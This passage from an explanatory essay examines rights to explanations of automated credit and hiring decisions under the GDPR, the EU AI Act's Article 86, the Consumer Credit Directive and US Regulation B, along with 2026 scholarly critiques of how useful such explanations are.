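None of these replies shows that the two aims of XAI conflict. Any lender that can run its own model can change an applicant's entries and report the result, even if the model is very complicated. The companies seem to have said little because they wanted to protect their methods or had not set up a better procedure. Similarly, some executives told the ICO in 2019 that organisations blamed technical difficulty when the real obstacle was cost.

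### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Two newer European laws also give people a right to an explanation, including for some decisions that the GDPR does not cover because a person took part in making them.

| Law | Decisions covered | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
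| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear and comprehensible explanation, including the logic and risks, and a review |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

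The AI Act's high-risk uses include recruitment and credit scoring. If an employer's program ranks job applicants and a manager then chooses whom to interview, Article 86 would require the employer to explain how the manager used the ranking. It would require less about the ranking itself, because "the main elements of the decision" need not include how the program calculated it. An explanation could therefore satisfy Article 86 without making the model less opaque.

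#### When the right applies

Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date still shown on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but it did not postpone Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also gives 2 December 2027 for these systems.

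The postponed provisions include Article 6, which defines which systems count as high-risk. The right has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and no rule yet in effect classifies any system as high-risk. The most likely reading is that nobody can use the right before December 2027, although a court could decide otherwise.

Many people may have to wait longer for an explanation, because another amended provision applies the Act to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design later changes significantly. An employer that bought its ranking program in 2026 and left it unchanged might never owe applicants an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

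#### Credit applicants have a different right

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides the right. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that it does not cover credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides the right there. According to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), the directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, so the delay to the AI Act matters little to someone who has just been refused a loan.

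The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and this information must be necessary and proportionate. The lender that refused everyone who wrote in capital letters would find it hard to justify its rule under these requirements.

The GDPR may change. The European Commission proposed amendments to it in November 2025. These were still under negotiation after the amendments to the AI Act had become law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

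### A weaker duty of AI literacy

The AI Act also contains a version of Burrell's remedy, education. Article 4 originally required companies that supply or use AI systems to ensure their staff had enough AI literacy. The Digital Omnibus replaced this with a duty to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and added that companies need not guarantee any particular level. The European Parliament and Council justified the change by citing the burden on companies, particularly small ones.

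Neither version requires anyone to teach the public. The duty covers employees and others who operate a system for the company. The people on whom they use the system are only a factor to consider when planning the training. The preamble says that education should equip "other affected persons" to make informed decisions, but it only encourages this in general terms. The 2019 citizens' juries put far more emphasis on education.

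Training staff could still help applicants indirectly, because an employee who knows that a score of −17 is not a forecast is less likely to give a caller bad advice. But the data scientists who misread SHAP charts had far more training than employees are likely to get under Article 4, so employees will probably also need to learn to read the particular explanations they pass on.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

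The United States has no general right to an explanation (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). But under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the federal rules that implement it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons.

The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help. It also requires a lender that uses a scoring system to name the factors that were actually the main reasons for its decision, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so a notice can list "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short.

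For the refused loan in the earlier example, a notice could list "income" and "debt" as the reasons. Both reasons would be true, and almost anyone could understand them, but the applicant would not learn how far either figure was from an acceptable one, or that the bank would refuse again unless both changed.

#### Choosing the reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the main reasons from a points-based scorecard. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The two can give different answers, as in this invented case:

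| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 points | 16 points | 25 points |
| Debt | 12 points | 20 points | 22 points |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant is 6 points short on income and 8 on debt, so debt ranks first. Compared with all applicants, the shortfalls are 15 and 10, so income ranks first. If a scorecard had a dozen factors, a notice with four reasons would leave most of them out, and the choice of comparison would help determine which. SHAP scores depend on the choice of baseline in the same way.

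The first comparison seems more useful to an applicant, because it shows how they differed from people who got a loan. Both methods assume that each factor contributes points separately. If a model combines income and debt in a more complicated way, the lender must first divide the combined effect between them, which raises the same difficulties as feature scores.

#### Withdrawn guidance on complex models

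In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises consumer lending, said that lenders must give accurate, specific reasons for refusing credit, even if their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons (summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*). A lender therefore could not lawfully use a model to refuse people if it could not explain the model's refusals. In a second circular, the CFPB (2023) said that lenders could not tick a reason on the agency's sample form when none of the printed reasons was accurate.

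The agency withdrew its guidance on complex models on 12 May 2025, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The law itself still requires lenders to give specific reasons, including when they use complex models, but lenders have lost an official statement of how the requirement applies to those models.

Some states are adding their own rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027, under a law the state re-enacted in May 2026.

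### Separate records for the public and for specialists

Refusal notices and replies to access requests go to one person after a decision, while public registers describe a system to the public as a whole. Britain's algorithmic transparency records, in which public bodies describe the algorithmic tools they use, have two tiers. The first is a short description for the general public, and the second gives specialists more technical detail.

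Like the proposal by Zhu and colleagues, this avoids using one text for both readers. A journalist or researcher can also compare the tiers and point out where the simple version misleads. Such a record is closer to the system-level justification that Pamuk wants than to an explanation for CK. She could learn from it that a public body uses a scoring tool, and perhaps what kinds of data go into it, but nothing about her own score.

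### Legally adequate and of little use?

Several authors argued in 2026 that companies can comply with these laws and still leave people no better off. Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction". He thinks technical explanations often give consumers nothing they can act on, either because they contain too little information or because they consist of formulas and weights with no clear connection to the person's situation. He wants the right to an explanation to include a legal justification, in which the lender defends the decision by legal and social standards.

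This would help the applicant who wrote in capital letters, who knows the rule and wants to know why it is acceptable. But a justification is useful only if it defends the rule the lender used. A lender could refuse someone because of their postcode and then write an excellent legal defence of a refusal based on income. Somebody needs a faithful technical explanation to catch this, even if the applicant never reads it. Górski argues from legal analysis and experience of building such systems, including feedback from users, so his case is weaker evidence of how often real explanations fail.

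#### An error nearby is not an error in this case

A more precise objection comes from Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They separate three things that people run together when they call a refusal wrong. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%:

- Would this person in fact repay?
- Given correct information about them, is their chance of repaying really above 90%?
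- What chance did the bank's model estimate from the information on file?

A refusal can be mistaken in the first sense and correct in the second. An applicant whose circumstances give them an 80% chance of repaying may well do so, but the bank has chosen not to take that risk. If the answer to the second question is yes and the model's estimate is below 90%, the bank has broken its own rule, and the applicant has a strong case.

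Freiesleben and colleagues argue that LIME and counterfactual explanations cannot establish that a particular decision was wrong. In their example, LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. This seems absurd, so the model is probably wrong about some similar cases, but it might still be right about this applicant. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation might show a rejected applicant that an otherwise identical person who earned £1 more would get the loan. The applicant could object that two such people deserve the same treatment, but the bank could agree and refuse both.

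They name three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision. The file may contain a wrong entry that changed the result, or the bank may have overlooked a fact that outweighs the rest. Or several equally good models may disagree about the applicant, in which case the bank has no good reason to rely on the one that rejected the application. They argue that people already have some rights to such evidence under the GDPR.

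The applicant with the outdated file has the first kind. That person most needs a copy of the data, which Article 15 provides separately from any explanation. The explanation is not sufficient, as Freiesleben and colleagues say, but if the file contains a hundred entries, a counterfactual that identifies the debt shows the applicant where to look for evidence and proves that the error mattered.

They also deliberately leave out challenges to the bank's own standards. An applicant who learns that the model would have approved them if they were white does not need to show that they would have repaid. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) uses a broader definition, under which people can contest a decision if they have enough information to demand that it be revoked. A counterfactual can meet this definition more easily, because a person may have good grounds for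 a demand before they can prove the decision was wrong.

SmarterArticles, a blog, combines these two papers with a literature review and concludes that the ruling in CK's favour may have less practical effect than it seems to. This goes further than the papers' evidence, because Górski and Freiesleben and colleagues show what certain explanations cannot do but did not collect companies' replies and measure how many people could use them.

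#### Saying what an explanation does not show

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) suggests a more modest improvement. Researchers would work out mathematically what a reader can safely conclude from a particular explanation, then attach a card that states in ordinary language which conclusions are safe and which are not. The paper develops one card for counterfactual explanations of loan decisions and another for SHAP scores in medical diagnosis, and argues that such cards could help companies meet the AI Act's requirements.

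For the refused loan, a card could state the assumptions that applicants easily miss in the bank's one-sentence counterfactual. A card for SHAP scores is harder to write, because the researchers can connect the scores to the model's predictions only if the model has no strong interactions, and the loan refusal depended on such an interaction.
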